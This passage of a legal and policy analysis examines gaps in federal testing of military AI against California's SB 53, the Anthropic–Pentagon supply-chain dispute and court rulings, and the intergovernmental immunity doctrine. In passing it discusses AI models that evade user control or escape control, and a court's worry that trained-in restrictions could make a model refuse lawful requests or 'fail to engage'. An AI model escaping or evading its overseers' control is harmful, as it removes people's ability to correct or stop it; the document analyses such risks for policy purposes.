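The main rules for most federal AI come from the White House budget office. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, write an impact assessment and monitor the results. These requirements are fairly similar to the assessment in SB 53, but neither M-25-21 nor M-25-22, the companion memorandum on buying AI, applies to national security systems.

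Federal law's definition of national security systems covers intelligence work, the command of military forces, weapons and classified systems, but not routine administration such as payroll. M-25-21 exempts national security systems, including Maven. It may apply to some of the paperwork that staff do on GenAI.mil, but administrative uses like these are the military uses least likely to cause a catastrophe.

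In October 2024, President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, and an accompanying framework. The framework prohibited certain uses and required agencies to assess, test and inventory high-impact ones. The memorandum directed the NSA and the Energy Department to develop classified tests of whether models could worsen cyber and nuclear threats. Together, these documents came closer than any other federal rule to covering the federal activity that SB 53 excludes.

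Trump's June order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with ideological mandates. The NSA and the Energy Department may still run classified tests under their general powers, but NSM-25 no longer requires them to.

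NSPM-11 has its own testing requirements, under which agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The controllability requirement overlaps with SB 53. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a model that evades its user's control would not meet the requirement.

The other properties mostly concern whether the model serves the agency well. A model that always gave a weapons laboratory correct answers would do very well on reliability, but under SB 53's definition those correct answers are the source of the risk. The privacy group EPIC separately criticises the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) for giving only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

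Federal testing also depends heavily on documents that the memorandum ordered other officials to write. A governance policy for AI in national security systems was due within 90 days, and it should match M-25-21 only "to the extent appropriate". The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods to two White House officials. Some of those methods may be classified. If the officials did this work well and on time, federal testing could be much better than it appears from the public record, but nobody outside the government could confirm it.

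The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 put more weight on speed. It called for vendors' newest models to be in military use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for realistic testing. It also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI", the department's term for its approach to safe and trustworthy AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, the term now includes using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

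The Pentagon can still set strict rules for using AI. Since 8 September 2026, its software developers have had to treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These requirements would also be useful for a cyber operation or a targeting tool, but they apply only to writing software.

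In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the department to set up a team to oversee AI models and to produce a common framework for assessing them by June 2027. The framework could also cover decision support and cyber tools, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Until it exists, individual programmes have more freedom to choose what to test.

The Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 might make testing of autonomous systems less independent. Section 917 would authorise a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command may design more realistic tests because it knows how it will fight, but it would also be judging equipment it wants to use. The House had not agreed to the provision.

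### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for some of the dangers that SB 53 covers. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of one model from each company, covering biological, cyber and software-development capabilities.

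These tests took place before a public release, which is different from a military deployment. Like a developer's own capability tests, they are less informative about a government version that has weaker safeguards or military tools.

Classified testing has a similar limit. From 2024, specialists at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude in a top-secret environment to find out whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information, so that the public could be prevented from getting it. A laboratory that wants the model's help with nuclear weapons work needs a different test, one that measures how much the model adds to a weapons programme and what happens if it is wrong.

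An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for assessing frontier models (DeCesare, 2026, *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean for GovCons*). Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's client alert, calls the result a "voluntary regulatory regime". Voluntary testing can be thorough, and developers have good reasons to cooperate with a government that is also a large customer. But voluntary testing doesn't replace a legal duty, because a developer can decline to take part or might offer only its public model.

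### What auditors have found

GAO's October report is the best recent evidence of whether the Defense Department follows its own rules, and the results are discouraging. Of the 64 tasks the department set out in 2022 for putting Responsible AI into practice, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.

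A council meant to help different parts of the department solve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had run into difficulties during the break that more collaboration could have helped with. The council has met again since, but it had no charter defining roles or how often it should meet.

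GAO also surveyed officials responsible for 10 AI projects. Their answers, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports them, were mixed:

- Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

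The first answer is partly good news, because it shows that teams were looking for risks. Most of the projects had taken initial steps to follow the principles, and some were at an early stage. The survey covered only 10 projects, and the department had 378 AI uses in February 2026, so it can't show how common these problems are. The projects also include older technologies such as automatic target recognition, as well as AI agents, so I would be wary of using the survey to judge how safe any particular language model is.

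The survey shows that the principles have little force. They come from a 2021 memorandum, which Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters was not a department instruction. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after GAO published them.

Earlier audits found related weaknesses. The DoD Inspector General reported in November 2024 that two basic policy documents were still drafts, which left the AI office's role unclear. The department has since fixed at least part of that problem by issuing a directive that sets out the office's responsibilities. GAO separately reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Defense Department, and recommended that all four require officials to collect lessons from such purchases systematically. Without that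 requirement, one programme can easily repeat another's mistakes.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half the staff of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The office must approve operational test plans for the largest weapons programmes, and Directive 3000.09 gives it further work on autonomous weapons.

### Which of SB 53's functions have a federal counterpart

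Federal testing is a good reason not to ask California to supervise autonomous weapons, but a much weaker reason to exclude cyber operations and nuclear weapons work, where the published rules require less and the exclusion removes more from SB 53's coverage. How federal testing compares with SB 53 also varies across the law's functions.

| Function in SB 53 | Federal counterpart for military use | Main weakness |
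|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Partial: Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11, voluntary testing by CAISI | The directive omits cyber tools and most decision support |
| Publication | Very little: audits and the test office's annual reports | No general duty to publish risk assessments of models |
| Incident reports | Partial: rules on cyber incidents, accidents and suspected war crimes | None of these rules is specific to AI |
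| Whistleblower channel | Substantial: protections for contractors, military personnel and intelligence staff | Different laws and channels for different employers |

The clearest gap is in public reporting. Although the test office's annual reports describe problems in major weapons programmes and GAO can obtain information that a journalist could not, neither regularly tells the public how frontier models perform in military use. The need for secrecy justifies much of this, but the government could publish more about its methods, such as which kinds of risk it tests for and whether it tests models with their safeguards relaxed.

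The nearest federal counterparts to SB 53's incident reporting rules are older rules written for other purposes. Defence contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours if it affects systems that hold protected defence information. The armed forces investigate serious accidents outside combat, and they must report suspected violations of the law of war. A model that escaped control might trigger one of these rules, depending on what it damaged, but possibly none would apply to a near miss. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but its public provisions don't use the term. Its classified annex may use it.

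Whistleblowers have the strongest legal protection. Section 4701 covers employees of defence contractors, section 3234 of title 50 of the US Code gives similar protection to employees and contractors of intelligence agencies who report through approved channels, and a separate law covers military personnel. But these laws depend on someone noticing the danger, and an engineer whose company never assessed the military use may have nothing to report.

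## Contract terms as a limit on military use: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Where federal testing leaves gaps, a developer can try to write its own limits into its contracts. Anthropic tried to keep two such limits on the Defense Department's use of Claude. The department responded by excluding the company from defence work, and courts in San Francisco and Washington have since ruled in opposite ways on Anthropic's challenges.

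### The demand and the two refusals

Anthropic's usage policy for defence customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

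In the autumn of 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memorandum, which gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Tillipman, *Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026).

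At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

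### The case each side made

Explaining Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare, Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for it, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei wrote that the company based these limits on its knowledge of how the models behave and was not trying to second-guess military operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

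Hegseth argued for the department that the law already set the limits on military use, and that a company that added its own was taking decisions that belonged to the President and the armed forces. At the February meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said in a declaration to the court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to the limits. This worried Michael, who thought Anthropic was claiming a role in approving operations. The judge saw it as an offer to relax the limits, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy.

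The department has a strong point about accountability, because voters cannot remove a company's executives, but it does not address Anthropic's objection about reliability. A commander may have full legal authority to use a model for a task it does badly, and the developer may be the first to know that the model is unreliable for that task.

### Two designations and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives federal agencies a similar power over their purchases. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

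On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under section 3252. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

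### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She relied largely on what officials had written in finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's four-page memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

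The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had applied for two years without complaint and officials mentioned a supply-chain risk only after the dispute became public.

She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. Anthropic could then have corrected a basic error in Michael's memorandum, which warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The company has no access to a model once the department has deployed it. The department later dropped this argument and said its real concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

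Section 3252 defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found procedural failures. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael's office, although the department's own rules required it to come from the under secretary for intelligence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which Lin thought was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

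Under the ruling, a developer in Anthropic's position can contest a punishment, but it can't make the government accept a usage limit. Lin accepted that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked, and her preliminary injunction had expressly left it free to replace Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). There had also been a dispute over whether the company's contract allowed the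 military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

Katsas reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this danger a "deeply sobering prospect".

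The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat). It rejected the free-speech claim because the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over the company's views on AI policy. It also found that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

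Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress wrote the act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

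The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the split is partly due to a difference between the statutes. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while the 2018 act refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. That wording supports the majority's reading, but "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and would usually take some of its meaning from them. Henderson's reading is more persuasive, because under the majority's reading, almost any safeguard that a supplier trains into a model would count as manipulation.

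The judges also described Anthropic's power over Claude differently. Lin called the usage policy for defence customers "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce by technical means. Katsas thought it could enforce the policy through training. The two accounts are consistent if Lin meant models already delivered, which Anthropic cannot change, and Katsas meant future models, which it can still shape. It is unclear whether the department's own tests would catch an unwanted restriction before a model went into use, but Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that they would miss one.

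The free-speech findings are harder to reconcile, because both courts were judging the same officials' motives in the same week. Lin was reviewing broader measures, including a ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors that the government conceded had no basis in statute. Those measures are easier to see as punishment than a decision to stop using one supplier's product is.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ.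 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation was still in force on 20 November.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. The two sides had negotiated it over a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

The language OpenAI published starts from "any lawful use" and then refers to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in law enforcement. After a public backlash, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March providing that, "consistent with applicable laws", nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

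OpenAI describes these terms as prohibitions, but Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, doubts that they restrict the department much. The surveillance term opens by referring to applicable laws, so it seems to prohibit only what those laws already prohibit, and the government is the first to interpret them. Because of the word "intentionally", the term may not cover information about Americans that the system produces as a by-product of another task. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted prohibitions that would apply even to lawful uses.

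OpenAI's contract may go slightly further than the law in one respect. The company says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". If so, it could hold the department to the 2023 version of its directive on autonomous weapons even if a weaker version replaces it. Tillipman points out that nobody can check how this works without the full text.

Google and xAI have reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" term, but less is known about their contracts because neither has published language comparable to OpenAI's. In a staff meeting, Altman predicted that a competitor, probably xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". He was guessing about a rival's contract that he had not negotiated.

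OpenAI relies more on its technical safeguards, such as its classifiers, than on the wording of its contract. The safeguards could prevent a prohibited use, whereas a contract claim would come afterwards. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning puts the safeguards at legal risk. If the definition depends on what a company does and not why, a classifier that blocks a lawful military request could expose OpenAI to the same designation. The department has accepted the safeguards for now, and OpenAI's position depends on the department continuing to accept them.

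### Why the type of agreement matters

A usage limit is useful only if the developer can act when the government ignores it. The developer's options depend on the type of agreement, and OpenAI did not say which type it had signed.

| Type of agreement | What happens in a dispute | Could it trigger SB 53's contract-conflict clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement contract | The developer usually has to keep working and claim money later | Yes |
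| "Other transaction" agreement, a flexible form often used for prototypes | Whatever the two sides negotiated | Probably, because it is a binding agreement even though it is not a procurement contract |
| Agreement with a prime contractor such as Palantir | The developer's claim is against the other company | Probably not |

Under an ordinary contract, the government can end the agreement for its own convenience and order changes to the work. The Contract Disputes Act gives the contractor a way to seek compensation, but a ruling may come months or years after the use the contractor objected to. Anthropic's $200 million agreement was an "other transaction" agreement, a type that falls outside the act, so any procedure for enforcing its limits had to come from the agreement itself.

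Anthropic's position was weaker still because most classified users reached Claude through Palantir. In such an arrangement, the limits on use may appear only in a commercial contract between the two companies. When Anthropic asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, the department cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

A developer could also threaten to withdraw its model, but withdrawal would not undo past uses and may not be possible. The Washington Post reported that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. Trump's order of 27 February threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

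### The same test in the contract and in SB 53

An "all lawful purposes" term and SB 53's exclusion both depend on whether the government's activity is lawful. A developer that accepts the term has no contractual right to refuse a lawful use, and SB 53 does not require it to assess in advance how that use could cause a catastrophe. Neither the contract nor SB 53 limits that use beyond what federal law does, although SB 53's duties that do not depend on catastrophic risk still apply.

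Legality is a poor guide to both of Anthropic's concerns. A model may be too unreliable for a lawful use, and the law may not yet address what the model makes possible. SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity has the first weakness too, because an unreliable model is no safer when its user acts legally.

The contract term and the exclusion do not match exactly. The department wanted its contractors and subcontractors to be as free to use Claude as it was. SB 53 excludes only the federal government's activity, so a developer may still have to assess what a contractor does on its own initiative. The government is also the first to decide what is lawful under the contract, while a California court could make the final decision under SB 53. A developer is unlikely to test the difference, because to argue that a military use falls outside the exclusion, it would have to accuse its own customer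 of breaking the law.

Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, would not have filled the gap that the exclusion leaves. Mass surveillance does not in itself cause deaths or property damage, so it falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk whoever does it. Most lawful killings by an autonomous weapon also fall outside that definition. The exclusion has some of its largest effects on offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's policy for defence customers allowed.

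SB 53 does not appear to have played any part in the litigation. Judge Lin did not mention it when describing the facts and both sides' arguments, and press reports of the D.C. Circuit's decision do not mention it either. Those who filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit included former judges, retired military officers, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google, but the docket entries up to August list no state. Outside court, Governor Newsom responded to the designation with an order on California's own purchasing.

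Neither side had much reason to cite SB 53. The act requires developers to disclose risks and restrictions but gives them no right to impose restrictions on a customer. It would not have helped Anthropic keep its two limits, and it did not stop the department from demanding their removal.

### Whether a usage term could suspend SB 53

An "all lawful purposes" term does not by itself trigger the contract-conflict clause, but it is less clear whether a term about how the model must behave does. In early 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a contract clause that would prohibit AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework that all its models will block requests for help with cyberattacks, then signs a contract containing the proposed clause. The developer could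 not supply the model the contract requires without violating its framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow.

The better view is that the developer can comply with both the act and the contract by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. It could argue instead that the two strictly conflict and that the act is suspended to that extent. It could also avoid the problem from the start by limiting the promise to its public models. The public would then at least learn that some customers might receive a model without the safeguard.

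The conflict could be strict if the contract also prohibited the developer from publishing the change. The developer might still be able to comply with both the contract and SB 53 by redacting details for national security reasons, unless the contract required it to hide that anything had changed. So the clause is most likely to apply to terms that forbid a specific disclosure, and a contract could include such a term while permitting all lawful uses. The full agreements are mostly secret or heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them combine the two.

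## Intergovernmental immunity: when a state may regulate a federal contractor

Anthropic could not impose its limits on the Defense Department, because a contract term needs both sides' consent, but a state can pass a law without the consent of either. No state may regulate the department itself unless Congress allows it, but AI developers are private companies, which states routinely regulate. The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity largely determines how far a state may regulate a company that works for the federal government.

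Courts derive both intergovernmental immunity and preemption from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Preemption requires a conflict between the state law and a federal law or policy, whereas immunity can apply even if Congress has never considered the subject. In a preemption case about health or safety, courts generally uphold the state law unless Congress clearly meant to displace it, but in an immunity case they strike it down unless Congress clearly authorised it. The choice of doctrine can therefore decide the case when Congress has been silent.

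### From a bank tax to a two-part test

The doctrine began with *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Maryland had taxed the notes of the Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. Chief Justice John Marshall held the tax unconstitutional because "the power to tax involves the power to destroy", and because the federal government had no vote in Maryland's legislature to defend itself. He concluded that a state could not tax federal operations or "in any manner control" them.

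Five years later, in *Osborn v. Bank of the United States*, the Supreme Court considered a hypothetical company that supplied the army. The Court wrote that a state could tax the company's property like anyone else's but could not control "the act of purchasing, or of conveying the articles purchased". Judges still distinguish between state laws that make federal work more expensive and state laws that control it.

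*Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) concerned a postal employee who drove a mail truck without a state licence. The Court held that Maryland could not require him to prove his competence to a state official before doing his job. It suggested that he might still have to obey general rules of the road, such as those on turning at street corners.

For more than a century after *McCulloch*, the Court struck down state laws that had even a remote effect on federal work. Rubenstein (2020), in *State Regulation of Federal Contractors*, gives the example of an Ohio law that required eating places to post a sign if they served margarine. In 1899 the Court refused to let Ohio enforce this small disclosure duty at a federal home for disabled veterans. The Court changed course in *James v. Dravo Contracting Co.* (1937), which let a state tax a federal contractor even if the tax raised the government's costs.

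The modern test has two parts. Under the first, a state law may not bind the federal government itself. A law that binds only a supplier passes this part, even if the supplier adds the cost to its price. Contractors seldom count as part of the government for this purpose, however closely officials supervise them.

The second part is whether the law treats the government or its contractors worse than similar businesses. In *Washington v. United States* (1983), the state normally taxed landowners on building materials. It could not tax the federal government as a landowner, so on federal projects it taxed the builder instead, at a slightly lower rate. The Court upheld the tax because the government was no worse off than a private landowner. It reasoned in part that nobody in a state legislature represents the federal government, but if a law also burdens the state's own residents, their votes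 discourage the legislature from making it too harsh.

### Liquor reports for two Air Force bases

The nearest precedent for a disclosure law that covers military suppliers is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *North Dakota v. United States* (1990). The Defense Department sold liquor to military personnel and their families at clubs and shops on two Air Force bases in the state. It paid neither the usual state taxes nor the wholesalers' markup, so North Dakota worried that people would resell the liquor off base. A state liquor official described purchases at a base in Washington State that amounted to 1,020 bottles per person in a year.

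North Dakota applied two rules to the suppliers. From 1978, everyone who brought liquor into the state had to file a monthly report of the amount. From 1986, out-of-state distillers that sold directly to a base also had to label every bottle as being for use only there. The labels cost three to five cents each, but five suppliers refused to ship to the bases, and a sixth raised its prices by up to $20.50 a case.

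The federal government sued, arguing that the rules violated its immunity and conflicted with a 1986 statute that told the military to buy spirits from "the most competitive source". All nine justices upheld the reporting rule, but only five upheld the labelling rule, and they did not agree on why.

| Opinion | Justices | Reports | Labels | When a contractor is immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens | 4 | Valid | Valid | If the law discriminates |
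| Scalia | 1 | Valid | Valid | If the law discriminates; no view on neutral laws |
| Brennan | 4 | Valid | Invalid | If the law discriminates or substantially interferes with a federal programme |

Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that both rules bound suppliers, so they did not regulate the government directly. He tested for discrimination by looking at the state's whole system for distributing liquor. Other retailers had to buy from licensed wholesalers in the state. The bases could do that too, or buy from distillers elsewhere if the distillers filed reports and used the labels. This choice made the military "the most favored customer in the State". He also found no conflict with the 1986 statute, because minimum-wage and safety laws raise a supplier's prices too, and nobody thought Congress had displaced those.

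Justice William Brennan replied that Stevens should have compared the military to a wholesaler, since both bought from out-of-state distillers, and a wholesaler's bottles needed no special label. Most of the expense came from keeping the military's bottles separate throughout production, and very little from the labels. He also argued that a contractor should be immune even from a neutral law if the law "actually and substantially interferes with specific federal programs".

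Justice Antonin Scalia cast the deciding vote on the labels for a reason that applies only to alcohol. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, lets states control liquor imports. In his view, North Dakota could have made the bases buy from local wholesalers like everyone else, so offering them another option did not discriminate against them.

*North Dakota* is good authority for a general reporting duty because even the four justices who wanted broader immunity accepted one. Stevens presumed they did so because the government had no evidence that the reports interfered with its purchasing. A more burdensome reporting duty might not be upheld.

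The case is also a less reliable guide for subjects other than alcohol. Stevens relied on the Twenty-first Amendment for a "strong presumption" that the rules were valid, and few other state laws have that support. The monthly reports disclosed how much liquor a company had shipped, which was not a military secret. Stevens also limited his reasoning to "civilian commercial issues" and said that courts properly defer to military leaders on discipline and operations. A duty to report how the armed forces use a product would be closer to operations than those reports were.

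Location also mattered, because the state and the federal government shared jurisdiction over both bases. In earlier cases, the Court had refused to let states regulate liquor sales on land where only the federal government had jurisdiction.

### Milk, builders' licences and nuclear workers

Stevens could cite *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943) as an earlier case in which a state regulated a military supplier. Pennsylvania set a minimum price for milk, and a dairy sold milk to an Army camp below that price. The Court let the state enforce the minimum against the dairy because the only effect on the government was that it might pay more.

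States can rely less on *Penn Dairies* than they once could. In 1963 the Court refused to let California enforce minimum milk prices on sales to military bases, because federal rules by then required officials to buy through open competition. Brennan thought *Penn Dairies* had depended on federal rules that accepted prices set by states. A valid state rule can therefore become invalid if Congress or an agency changes how the government buys.

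The Court was stricter about state licences. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), Arkansas had fined a company for working on a federal construction project without a state builder's licence. Federal law required officials to choose the lowest "responsible" bidder, and its criteria for responsibility were similar to the state's. The Court held that the licence requirement would give Arkansas "a virtual power of review" over the federal choice. It quoted *Johnson* at length, although the postal driver in that case was a federal employee and the builder was a private company.

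Arkansas's law applied to every builder, so *Leslie Miller* shows that a neutral law can be invalid. It is less clear which doctrine made it invalid, because the opinion mentions both immunity and a conflict with federal purchasing law. Stevens classed it as a preemption case and Brennan as an immunity case. Rubenstein, who prefers Stevens's view, argues that the decision did not create a general ban on licensing federal contractors, and that the result should depend on the purchasing rules in each case.

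Discrimination was the only issue in *United States v. Washington* (2022). The state had made it easier for federal contract workers at Hanford, a former plutonium factory, to get workers' compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. Other workers in the state did not get this presumption, so the federal government faced costs that other employers did not. The Court unanimously struck down the law, even though its purpose was to help sick workers.

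### How the Ninth Circuit has applied the test

Federal courts in California must also follow the Ninth Circuit, which has decided several cases about contractors. It took a broad view of immunity in *The Boeing Company v. Raphael* (2014), which later courts cite as *Boeing v. Movassaghi*. Boeing was cleaning up radioactive waste for the Department of Energy at the Santa Susana Field Laboratory near Los Angeles, where a reactor had partly melted down in 1959. The department planned to make the land safe enough for suburban homes. A California law required the land to be safe enough for a family to live entirely on food grown there, and the parties accepted that cleaning the groundwater to this standard could take 50,000 years.

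The court found that the law failed both parts of the test. The law regulated the department directly because it let California compel a "responsible party", which included the department, to pay for the cleanup or carry it out. It also replaced the standards in Boeing's federal contract with the state's own. Discrimination was easier to decide because California did not dispute that it had singled out this site for stricter rules.

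The court was more receptive to inspections. In *United States v. California* (2019), it allowed most of a law under which the state's Attorney General reviewed conditions in immigration detention centres, because other detention facilities in California already faced similar inspections. It rejected the part of the law requiring a review of how detainees had been arrested and transferred, which the state required only for immigration detention. The court added that a discriminatory burden is unlawful however small.

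California had less success when it tried to close the privately run centres. In 2019 it banned private detention facilities in the state. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used private companies for almost all its detention there, and another state law stopped local governments from offering it more space, so the ban would have forced the agency to run its own centres or move detainees elsewhere. In *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), eight of the eleven Ninth Circuit judges who reheard the case concluded that the ban probably violated the federal government's immunity. They reasoned that California could not stop ICE from hiring private operators, just as Arkansas could not veto the federal government's choice of a builder.

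Chief Judge Mary Murguia, writing for the three dissenters, accepted that the ban substantially interfered with important federal operations and said it might deserve to be struck down. But the ban applied to companies, not to ICE, and the majority had not found that it discriminated. In her view, a lower court could not extend immunity beyond the Supreme Court's two-part test.

Two decisions from 2025 show how much ordinary regulation states can still impose after *Newsom*. GEO, a private prison company, paid immigration detainees in Tacoma, Washington, $1 a day for work such as cooking and cleaning. In *Nwauzor v. GEO Group*, the court held that Washington's minimum wage applied to the detainees (cited in Rubenstein, *Within Bounds*, 2026). The state exempted people held in its own institutions, but the court compared GEO with other private operators, which had no exemption.

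The second decision, the Ninth Circuit's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Inslee* (2025), concerned the same centre. Washington had required private detention facilities to provide clean rooms, nutritious food and free hygiene items, and to admit state inspectors without notice. GEO operated the only facility the law covered, but the court held that the law did not regulate ICE directly, because it changed how GEO treated detainees without limiting whom ICE could detain or which company ICE could hire.

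This is hard to reconcile with *Boeing*, in which the court objected to a law that controlled how a contractor did its federal work, because rules about food and hygiene do that too. The court gave two main reasons for treating *Inslee* differently. California's cleanup law in *Boeing* had imposed duties on the federal government itself, and GEO's contract with ICE required it to follow state standards if they were the most stringent. A contractor without such a clause in its contract could argue that *Boeing* was still the closer case.

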